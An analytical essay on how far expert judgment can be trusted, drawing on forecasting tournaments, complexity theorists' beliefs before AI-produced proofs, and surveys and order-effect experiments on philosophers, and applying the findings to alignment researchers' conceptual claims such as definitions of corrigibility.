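Nobody has scored alignment researchers' conceptual claims against tests agreed in advance, but researchers have scored experts in other fields, sometimes decades after the experts made their claims. The results vary widely by field, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the experts could learn from their mistakes.

### Where experience turns into skill

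The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and the professional must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

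Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could tell an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but detailed interviews revealed a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. An infected infant soon becomes obviously ill, so a nurse who sees many infants learns which early signs predicted infection.

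Feedback doesn't help when there is nothing to learn. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Misleading feedback is worse. One early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

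James Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992), a review of evidence on different professions, fits this account. It found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Shanteau thought earlier researchers had disagreed about experts because some had studied fields like physics and others fields like clinical psychology. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

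Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that most professions are like this, and that neither the professionals nor the people who watch them can easily tell where the skill stops.

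Alignment researchers are probably like this too. Someone who trains models every week gets quick feedback about what training does. The same person may have firm opinions about how to define corrigibility, but the only quick feedback on those comes from readers. If readers like arguments that fit their assumptions, the researcher will get better at producing such arguments and, like the physician, will see each success as confirmation.

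Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgments that come to mind without deliberation, whereas alignment researchers argue at length, which surely catches some errors. But researchers still rely on intuition to decide which premises are plausible and when to stop looking for flaws. Kahneman and Klein also note that people's confidence often depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, so weak, redundant evidence tends to make them overconfident. Essays that all start from the same picture of advanced AI could have this effect, because they would be consistent with one another even if that picture were wrong.

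### When a model of the expert beats the expert

Simple formulas often do better than experts when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical predictions. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas were often wrong too, but they used weak cues consistently. People given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

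In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles. For each clinician, Goldberg then fitted a statistical model to predict that clinician's answers. On new cases, the models almost always classified patients more accurately than the clinicians they were fitted to.

An AI system that predicts an expert's verdict might likewise leave out the effects of tiredness or a bad mood, and so be right slightly more often than the expert. But such a model removes only the errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If a clinician consistently gave too much weight to one test scale, Goldberg's model of that clinician would do so too. Any mistaken assumptions that a whole camp of alignment researchers shares are also consistent errors, so a model that predicts their verdicts would repeat them.

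### Political forecasters

Long-range political forecasting is an unpromising field by Kahneman and Klein's standards, because outcomes are irregular and feedback takes years. Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing how well people do it, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made a living by advising or commenting on political and economic affairs. For each question, they typically gave probabilities for three outcomes: no change, more of something (such as economic growth), or less of it. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 of these probabilities and compared them with what later happened.

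On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. They did no better than attentive newspaper readers. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends did better, and formal statistical models did better still.

The better forecasters differed from the rest mainly in how they reasoned, and much less in their credentials or politics. Tetlock called them foxes. They drew on several theories, doubted them all and changed their minds fairly easily. The worse forecasters, whom he called hedgehogs, explained as much as possible with one favorite theory. They did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more helped them find reasons for what they already believed.

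Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task itself was impossible. They ask readers to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could say how. This can't be the whole explanation if simple rules beat the experts, because then there was something to predict, and the experts either missed it or added noise to their predictions.

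Later work confirmed that people can get better at forecasting, at least on short-range questions. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored forecasting tournaments on world events, with questions that mostly resolved within a year. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent, and that people in teams did better than people working alone. Combining many forecasts helped further, particularly when the researchers gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average toward 0 or 100 percent. Pushing the average makes sense if forecasters have each noticed different evidence, because the group then knows more than any member, but it makes the group overconfident if they have all read the same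 things.

All of these improvements depended on scoring forecasts against what happened. The researchers knew the training worked because trained people scored better than untrained people, and they found the best forecasters by their scores.

### A tournament about catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is closer to alignment in subject. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

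By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of participants.

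Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Their forecasts included scores on three standard tests for language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and the date when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
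| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less wrong about climate technology and more wrong about AI. This may partly explain why the overall scores were so close. The experts did forecast AI more accurately, but the four outcomes in the table all depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

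Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the trend. The choice of questions favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

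The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help decide whose views on long-run risk to believe. It didn't, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks were all close to zero. This is limited evidence, because 38 questions measure skill rather poorly. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero with 169 people. A strong relationship would probably still have been visible.

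Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who do this kind of work themselves, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject. Feedback on accuracy is slow, they wrote, and there are few good proxies for long-run outcomes.

### Paying people to persuade

The participants also had months to argue and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that the median expert gave a 20 percent probability to a catastrophe by 2100 and 6 percent to human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

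Several participants blamed the format for how little people's views moved. They argued in written comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and knew most of their teammates only as anonymous usernames. But the format was probably not the main cause, since the institute's later eight-week project gave 22 people much more time and their views moved hardly any further. One reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

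A quick poll of experts may therefore give a developer much the same answer as a long debate among them would, at least on questions like these. The wording of the question may affect the answer more than debate does. Members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject before and were used to probabilities.

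The institute also scored people on how well they predicted one another's answers, partly because such scores might show early on whose long-range forecasts are reliable. The best predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Those lower numbers may be right, but the predictors may also have scored well just because their views were typical of the group. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with typical views will predict the group well, whether or not the group is right.

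### What complexity theorists believed before the proofs

Mathematics offers another test, because in 2026 AI systems settled many problems that experts had long had opinions about. Only opinions from before the proof count, since people who know an answer easily convince themselves that they expected it. The record is best in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

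William Gasarch polled the field three times on whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The third poll, published in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), had 124 respondents. Among people who answered yes or no, the share who thought P and NP were different barely changed, from 87 percent in 2002 to 91 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Among all respondents, it rose from 61 percent to 83 percent and then 88 percent, which Gasarch took partly as a sign of a maturing field. But in 2002 people wrote free answers, and 22 percent said they didn't know, while the 2019 online form offered only yes or no. A forecast of experts' yes-or-no verdicts would also leave out their uncertainty.

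Gasarch also separated respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem from the rest. On P = BPP, the claim that fast algorithms never really need randomness, 98 percent of the first group said yes, compared with 60 percent of the others. Even within a technical field, the size of a consensus depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

The 2026 proofs leave both of those questions open. They do settle other statements, but none of the polls included a question on whether those statements were true, so expert opinion on them is recorded only in scattered remarks.

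**The Unique Games Conjecture** states roughly that even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard to find, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Subhash Khot won a major prize in 2014 largely for proposing and exploring the conjecture. At the time, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that there was "no firm consensus" on whether it was true. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a result that brought researchers about halfway to a proof of the conjecture. Boaz Barak, who had believed the conjecture false, then thought it was most likely true, and a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity reported going from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true". OpenAI published a proof in October 2026. The field had been divided,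 and the people known to have changed their minds in 2018 moved toward the correct answer.

**L = BPL** is the counterpart of P = BPP for computations with very little memory, and OpenAI proved it in the same release. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the day after, Aaronson said that its truth had never been in serious doubt. In a 2019 column, Gasarch observed that L = RL, a weaker statement that follows from L = BPL, seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and added "Maybe it's not true!" It was a passing remark, and most experts may well have been as confident as Aaronson remembers. But it is the only opinion here from before the proof, and in it Gasarch treated the lack of a proof as evidence against a true statement.

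The **Exponential Time Hypothesis**, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, turned out to be false. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an algorithm in October that runs in time about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent, and that Anthropic soon released its own paper. By late November there was a much simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) described in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

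It isn't clear how many experts had believed the hypothesis, because people can rely on an assumption without believing it. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, Paul Beame noted that the field had "a lot riding on" a stronger version, which he thought could plausibly be false. He suggested asking people about both versions, and Gasarch offered to do so in the next poll.

Experts could have spent a lifetime solving real 3-SAT problems without seeing anything to suggest that the hypothesis was false. With base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, the new algorithm's exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables, and still about 0.67n for 10^30 variables, far more than any computer could store.

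### How much the mathematical record can prove

Three cases don't give an error rate, and adding more famous ones doesn't help much. In November 2026 an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But a named conjecture mainly shows what its proposers thought, and they may only have thought it worth investigating.

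Wrong beliefs that a problem is hard also tend to get settled sooner than right ones. In *NP is Hard* (2018), Lance Fortnow pointed out that a single algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme case because it implies that P differs from NP, so proving it would also solve the most famous problem in the field. It was always far more likely to be refuted soon than proved soon. A tally of recently settled beliefs would therefore make complexity theorists look worse than they are.

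Fortnow's impression in 2018 was that experts' predictions in complexity theory had been very good. He wrote that the major surprises had all come in the field's first two decades, and that since the early 1990s some proofs had been surprising but the theorems had not. This was one expert's recollection, not a count. Someone could now do a count by taking the 372 results in OpenAI's October release and searching for what people had written about each problem beforehand. Probabilities would be especially useful, such as those Ryan Williams published in 2018. He gave P = NP a 20 percent chance, which Fortnow thought was nearly 20 points too high.

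Even an excellent score would be weak evidence about alignment, because mathematicians get constant feedback from smaller proofs. Someone who works on a conjecture for ten years tries to prove hundreds of lesser statements, and gradually learns which kinds of guess hold up as some prove true and others meet counterexamples. Barak argued in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012) that researchers shouldn't disregard such evidence just because it falls short of a proof. The 2018 result on unique games, for example, gave doubters a checked fact to respond to eight years before the full answer arrived.

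Nobody can partly prove a claim about what "corrigible" ought to mean, because theorems about a definition don't settle whether to adopt it. Alignment researchers will therefore probably be right less often on conceptual questions than complexity theorists have been in their own field.

### When no answer ever comes

Kahneman and Klein's conditions are the easiest of these findings to apply to conceptual questions in alignment, because we can check whether experts get good feedback without knowing whether they are right. Alignment researchers mostly don't get good feedback on these questions. Their years of experience and their confidence are therefore poor reasons to think their verdicts are right, though the lack of feedback doesn't show that the verdicts are wrong.

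Tetlock's distinction between foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who rely on one, might also be useful, because a questionnaire can measure how people think before anyone knows the answers. A developer could try to fill a panel with alignment researchers who approach the problem in several ways and have changed their minds in public. But the evidence that foxes do better comes from forecasting political events, and people who follow one idea a long way may do better on conceptual questions. The developer would have no scores to check which group was more accurate.

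Taking the median of experts' views wouldn't remove a misconception they share, just as it couldn't correct the tournament's AI forecasts, because both groups' forecasts were too low. A developer also can't simply pick the camp with the best short-run forecasts, because in the tournament those forecasts gave almost no guidance about whom to trust even on the long-run questions, which have answers.

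One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. People disagree about what would count as AGI, so the organizers asked what one well-known person will say instead. This will let them score every forecast in 2030, but someone who thinks Bostrom has the wrong concept of AGI will have no reason to change their mind.

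## What studies of philosophers show about expert judgment

Philosophers are the closest comparison for alignment researchers who work on conceptual questions. They train for years in building and criticizing arguments, but they never get confirmation from outside the field of who was right about a question like free will. Carlsmith considers the human record on such questions weak because people disagree about them much more widely and persistently than they do about questions in the empirical sciences. But he also thinks human judgment provides "some signal", and asks readers to consider their own attempts to think about philosophy or politics.

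Two large surveys show how much philosophers disagree, and a series of experiments tests whether their judgments depend on things that shouldn't matter. Researchers can do both kinds of study without knowing the right answers to the philosophical questions.

### What philosophers believe

In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer 30 questions. Of those invited, 931 completed the survey (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions and a much broader group, and 1,785 people completed it. To measure change, they compared the 2009 answers with those of 648 philosophers who worked at similar departments in 2020.

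| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 | Next answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | No | 73% | 74% | Yes | 15% | 13% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, even if every event has a cause that fixes it | 59% | 63% | Yes, because not every event does | 14% | 13% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 57% | 57% | No | 27% | 26% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes | 56% | 60% | No | 28% | 26% |
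| Newcomb's problem | Take two boxes | 31% | 31% | Take one box | 21% | 20% |

The remaining philosophers chose a less popular answer, accepted several, rejected them all, were undecided or skipped the question.

The numbers hardly moved in eleven years. One of the largest changes was in the share who think that the word "knows" sets the same standard in every conversation, which fell from 31 to 21 percent. Among people who took both surveys, most positions gained or lost less than 2 points. (These are net figures, so they would miss two people who had swapped opinions.)

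Philosophers as a group didn't move noticeably closer to agreement between 2009 and 2020. On 29 questions that surveys asked in both years, the most popular answer got an average of 65 percent of respondents who picked a listed answer in 2009, and 66 percent in 2020. If exactly one listed answer to each question is right, these respondents were right at most about two-thirds of the time on average, even if the most popular answer was always the right one.

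But philosophers don't divide into two fixed camps. When Bourget and Chalmers looked for underlying dimensions in the 2020 answers, the strongest explained only 12 percent of the variation. Theists tend to reject physicalism about the mind, but their theism is a weak guide to most of their other views. So a majority in philosophy isn't just one large camp repeating its opinion on every question, as seems to happen in some alignment debates.

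In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to predict the results of their survey. The 216 invited faculty members who tried were off by 15 percentage points on average, even after Bourget and Chalmers corrected for their underestimating how many would refuse to choose. They expected an even split on whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, but 71 percent of those who took a side said that some are. They predicted the wrong leading answer on four questions. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey made similar mistakes about their colleagues.

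### Why specialists disagree with everyone else

A developer might reasonably prefer specialists' opinions to those of a whole profession. In the 2009 survey, specialists' answers differed from other philosophers' by about 9 points on average. Some differences were much larger, and two of them are especially useful for thinking about alignment.

Newcomb's problem is a standard puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A player can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Those who favor taking both argue that the million is already there or it isn't, so taking both always yields a thousand dollars more. Those who favor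 taking only the closed box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million.

In 2020, 23 percent of decision theorists who picked a listed answer to Newcomb's problem favored taking one box, compared with 46 percent of other philosophers. Alignment researchers use the same problem to think about how an AI system should act when others can predict its choices, and those who write about decision theory on LessWrong tend to favor one box. Both groups could claim to be the experts, but they lean in opposite directions, so a forecast of "what decision theorists think" depends on which group the term covers.

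The other difference is about God. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78 percent were theists in 2020, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. This could mean that people who closely study the arguments for God find them convincing, but religious people also have more reason to study the philosophy of religion. If nobody changed their mind, theists would have to be about twelve times as likely as atheists to go into the field to produce these numbers, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

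Selection is a less plausible explanation for decision theorists' views on Newcomb's problem, since few students arrive at university with a firm opinion about it. Decision theorists probably acquired their view from the arguments, or from teachers and textbooks that favored it. A study that followed people from before they chose a specialty would show how many changed their minds, but not whether they had good reasons, because a persuasive but mistaken argument would convince people too.

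People may enter alignment because they already accept the case for AI danger, much as people may enter philosophy of religion because they already believe in God. They are less likely to enter it because of a view on how to define corrigibility, which makes that question more like Newcomb's problem in decision theory. If specialists agreed on a definition, a developer should still check whether they all learned it from the same few essays.

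Specialists were also somewhat more likely than other philosophers to reject the listed answers (15 percent of the time versus 12 percent in 2009), for instance because they found the question unclear or preferred an intermediate view. On whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason, 39 percent of specialists rejected the choice. A forecast that allows only yes or no would leave out these objections, which may be the most informative part of a specialist's opinion.

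### The same cases in a different order

If philosophical training makes judgments more reliable, philosophers should at least be less sensitive than other people to the order in which they read two cases. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested this with well-known moral puzzles. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path.

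Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with two other groups and found that the order in which cases were presented affected judgments by a similar amount in all three. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, Schwitzgebel (2011) reports one comparison in which reversing the order changed a result from 54 to 73 percent among philosophers, and from 50 to 75 percent among those with doctorates in ethics. Cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a child, gave similar results.

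*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reported that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The main example was the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46 percent after seeing them in the other. This was more worrying than the effect on judgments about single cases, because philosophers build theories out of such principles.

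Critics could reply that the philosophers had answered carelessly or weren't experts on these puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, designed a larger experiment to give expertise the best chance of reducing bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor that drops the victim in front of the boxcar.

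The experimenters asked half of the participants, chosen at random, to reflect on the case by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds for the first case compared with 49 for the others.

The order of the scenarios still had a large effect. People rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. They gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 percent of the time when Switch came first and 45 percent when it came second, apparently because they tried to stay consistent with the harsh rating they had just given Push. The effect was about the same for philosophers as for everyone else, and reflection didn't reduce it.

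The one in five philosophers who claimed expertise on exactly these puzzles, and the two in five who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, were influenced by the order of the cases about as much as other philosophers were. Among professors who specialize in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. Averaged across the two orders, 41 percent of these ethicists were right if the cases deserve the same rating, and 59 percent if they don't. This comparison included only 99 ethicists, so the exact figures could be well off. The experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for experts, though it had enough people to detect even a small difference between philosophers and everyone else.

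The participants then chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 percent preferred the gamble when the description mentioned how many people would die, but only 32 percent did when it mentioned how many would be saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

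This result is less damaging than it looks. Both programs save 200 people on average, so a philosopher who considers them equally good makes no mistake by choosing either. Readers may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people's answers to the same wording changed when they had already seen a problem with the opposite wording, which this interpretation can't easily explain.

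### Later tests

The effect on principles did not replicate in the 2015 experiment. 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading Switch first, and 62 percent after reading it second, a difference easily explained by chance. But the cases they read did influence their views on another principle. After reading Drop, 32 percent said that helping several people by harming one is morally better if the harm is personal and face-to-face, compared with 22 percent after reading Push. People without philosophical training showed no clear change. Philosophers may be better at noticing when a principle conflicts with their judgment of a case, and so more likely to adjust the principle even when the judgment is wrong.

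The effect of order on judgments about cases has held up better. Later studies have confirmed it, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Bourget and Chalmers also tested for it in the 2020 survey, which showed its questions in random order, and found it in a much larger group of philosophers. Among philosophers who picked an answer, 89 percent would divert the trolley when the two trolley questions came in one order, and 78 percent when they came in the other.

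The same survey contains the best evidence that such effects are unusual. Bourget and Chalmers checked nine other pairs of related questions, such as whether God exists and why the universe is suitable for life, and found no reliable order effects. When they checked every possible pair, they found only one other strong effect, between two questions with no obvious connection. The philosophers were choosing between general theories instead of reacting to a story, and most had probably settled their opinions long before, though a stable opinion can still be wrong.

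In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) measured expertise with a validated test of knowledge about the free will debate instead of relying on people's own claims. Extraversion still influenced the judgments of people who knew the debate well. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether moral judgments change when people imagine doing something themselves instead of watching someone else do it. Philosophers' judgments changed about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction, so training may change a bias without removing it.

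*Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, published in Daily Nous by the study's investigators, describes a study of language with more mixed results. Philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that a word normally invites but the context rules out. For instance, someone who "sees" a problem needn't be looking at anything. But philosophers were just as prone to a related bias, in which a word's most familiar sense influences how people understand a sentence that uses it differently. Alignment researchers may well be prone to this bias too, since they apply everyday words such as "goal", "deception" and "want" to machines.

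These experiments all gave people short questions and little time, whereas alignment researchers may spend months on a definition. But the philosophers who already had stable opinions had presumably thought about the questions beforehand, and they were swayed anyway. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who are still inclined to think that the top experts, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers made the trolley problem famous, wouldn't be swayed much.

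A developer can run this kind of test on alignment experts without knowing the correct answers. Half of a panel would read two definitions of corrigibility in one order, and the other half would read them in reverse. A large difference between the halves' judgments would show that the judgments depended heavily on the order of the definitions, and an AI system trained to predict the panel would learn to reproduce that difference.

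### Has philosophy made progress?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argued that philosophy makes progress, but less than the hard sciences if we measure progress by how far a field has converged on the truth about its big questions. His argument doesn't require knowing the truth, because if philosophers had converged on it, they would largely agree, and the survey shows that they don't.

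The argument is about the field as a whole, so some philosophers may still have found the truth. It also doesn't explain why philosophers disagree. Part of the reason may be that physics, psychology and other subjects split off from philosophy once researchers had good methods for their questions, so their successes no longer count as philosophy's. The questions that remain are the ones no method has settled, so the surveys probably make philosophers look worse at conceptual questions than they have been over the long run.

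A common reply to pessimism about philosophy is that philosophers have ruled out many views, even if they haven't agreed on which of the remaining ones is true. The usual example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples that most philosophers consider decisive. In a similar case, someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Their belief is justified and true, but they don't seem to know what time it is. Yet in a 2020 survey, 24 percent of respondents with an opinion still accepted the theory or leaned toward it, as did 20 percent of specialists who picked a listed answer.

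Sense-datum theory is a better example for defenders of expert judgment. It holds that we directly perceive only items in the mind, such as patches of color. Leading philosophers, including Bertrand Russell, defended it a century ago, but only 5 percent of philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted it, and philosophers of mind were even less likely than others to do so. The theory may simply have gone out of fashion, but a newcomer can at least read and check a widely accepted objection to it.

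A developer should therefore give more weight to an alignment panel that rejects a definition because of a specific counterexample than to one that endorses a definition.

The surveys also give little support to defenders' claim that philosophers agree about smaller questions. Philosophers split 42 to 41 percent on whether time travel is possible, and 42 to 30 percent on whether a statue and the clay it is made of are two things or one. But this isn't a fair test, because the organizers chose questions that philosophers argue about, and nobody surveys the profession on points that everyone accepts.

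Philosophers seem to agree about which views fit together, though they disagree about which combination to accept. Those who think morality consists of facts nearly always think moral statements can be true or false, and those who think the past and future are as real as the present nearly always reject the idea that time really passes. Carlsmith similarly observes that the clearest progress in philosophy consists of results such as proofs and clearly valid arguments, which still leave people to decide whether to accept the premises. He also sees a fair amount of agreement about which work is good. Experts may therefore be more reliable about whether a safety argument's conclusion follows from its premises than about whether those premises are true.

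Another reply accepts the experimental results but holds that philosophers' expertise is skill with arguments, for which quick reactions to stories about boxcars are at most raw material. Some evidence suggests that philosophers have this skill. In earlier studies that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, philosophers did unusually well on math problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. The lack of order effects on most theoretical questions also fits this reply.

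Skill with arguments isn't enough to make philosophers' conclusions reliable, though, because they often defend their premises by appealing to cases. The philosophers who changed their principle about personal harm after reading about a push were reasoning from a case to a general claim, as they were trained to do. If the initial judgment about a case is unreliable, good reasoning will carry any error into the theory. The same could happen when an alignment researcher rejects a definition of corrigibility because it gives an intuitively wrong answer about an imagined agent. Several researchers should separately judge different versions of the case before anyone treats it as a counterexample.

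### How alignment differs from philosophy

Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years, while most work on alignment is from this century. Some of the disagreement in alignment may therefore exist only because people haven't yet done the obvious work, and Carlsmith describes the debate as young and immature. This is a reason to be more hopeful about open disputes in alignment than in philosophy, but also to trust alignment's existing points of agreement less, since critics have had little time to attack them. Carlsmith worries that if the disagreement persisted after far more research, some of the people who make critical decisions could easily remain wrong.

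The 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and many more didn't qualify for it. Philosophers learned from different teachers in different countries, and a graduate student can make a career by refuting a professor. Alignment has far fewer researchers, many of whom read the same forum and work for a handful of organizations. A small field can correct a mistake quickly if the right people notice it, as when Christiano helped find the flaw in debate, but it can also adopt one quickly. Alignment researchers' errors are probably more correlated than philosophers' are, so other things being equal, an 80 percent consensus should count for less in alignment than in philosophy.

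Philosophers may also disagree more than their evidence requires, because journals rarely publish papers that only endorse someone else's view. Alignment researchers often work in teams that have to choose a plan, which pushes them toward agreement whether or not they have found the truth. Many also work for companies that would prefer certain answers, such as that current methods are good enough.

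Someone who asks what knowledge is usually wants to capture a concept that people already have, whereas someone who defines corrigibility wants to build a system that people can correct, and can drop parts of the ordinary concept that don't help. Two researchers who disagree about what the word means may still agree that a definition would prevent a particular disaster. Some conceptual questions in alignment are therefore easier than they look, provided that people agree on what the definition is for. They don't agree on this when they argue about whether an agent may encourage its own shutdown.

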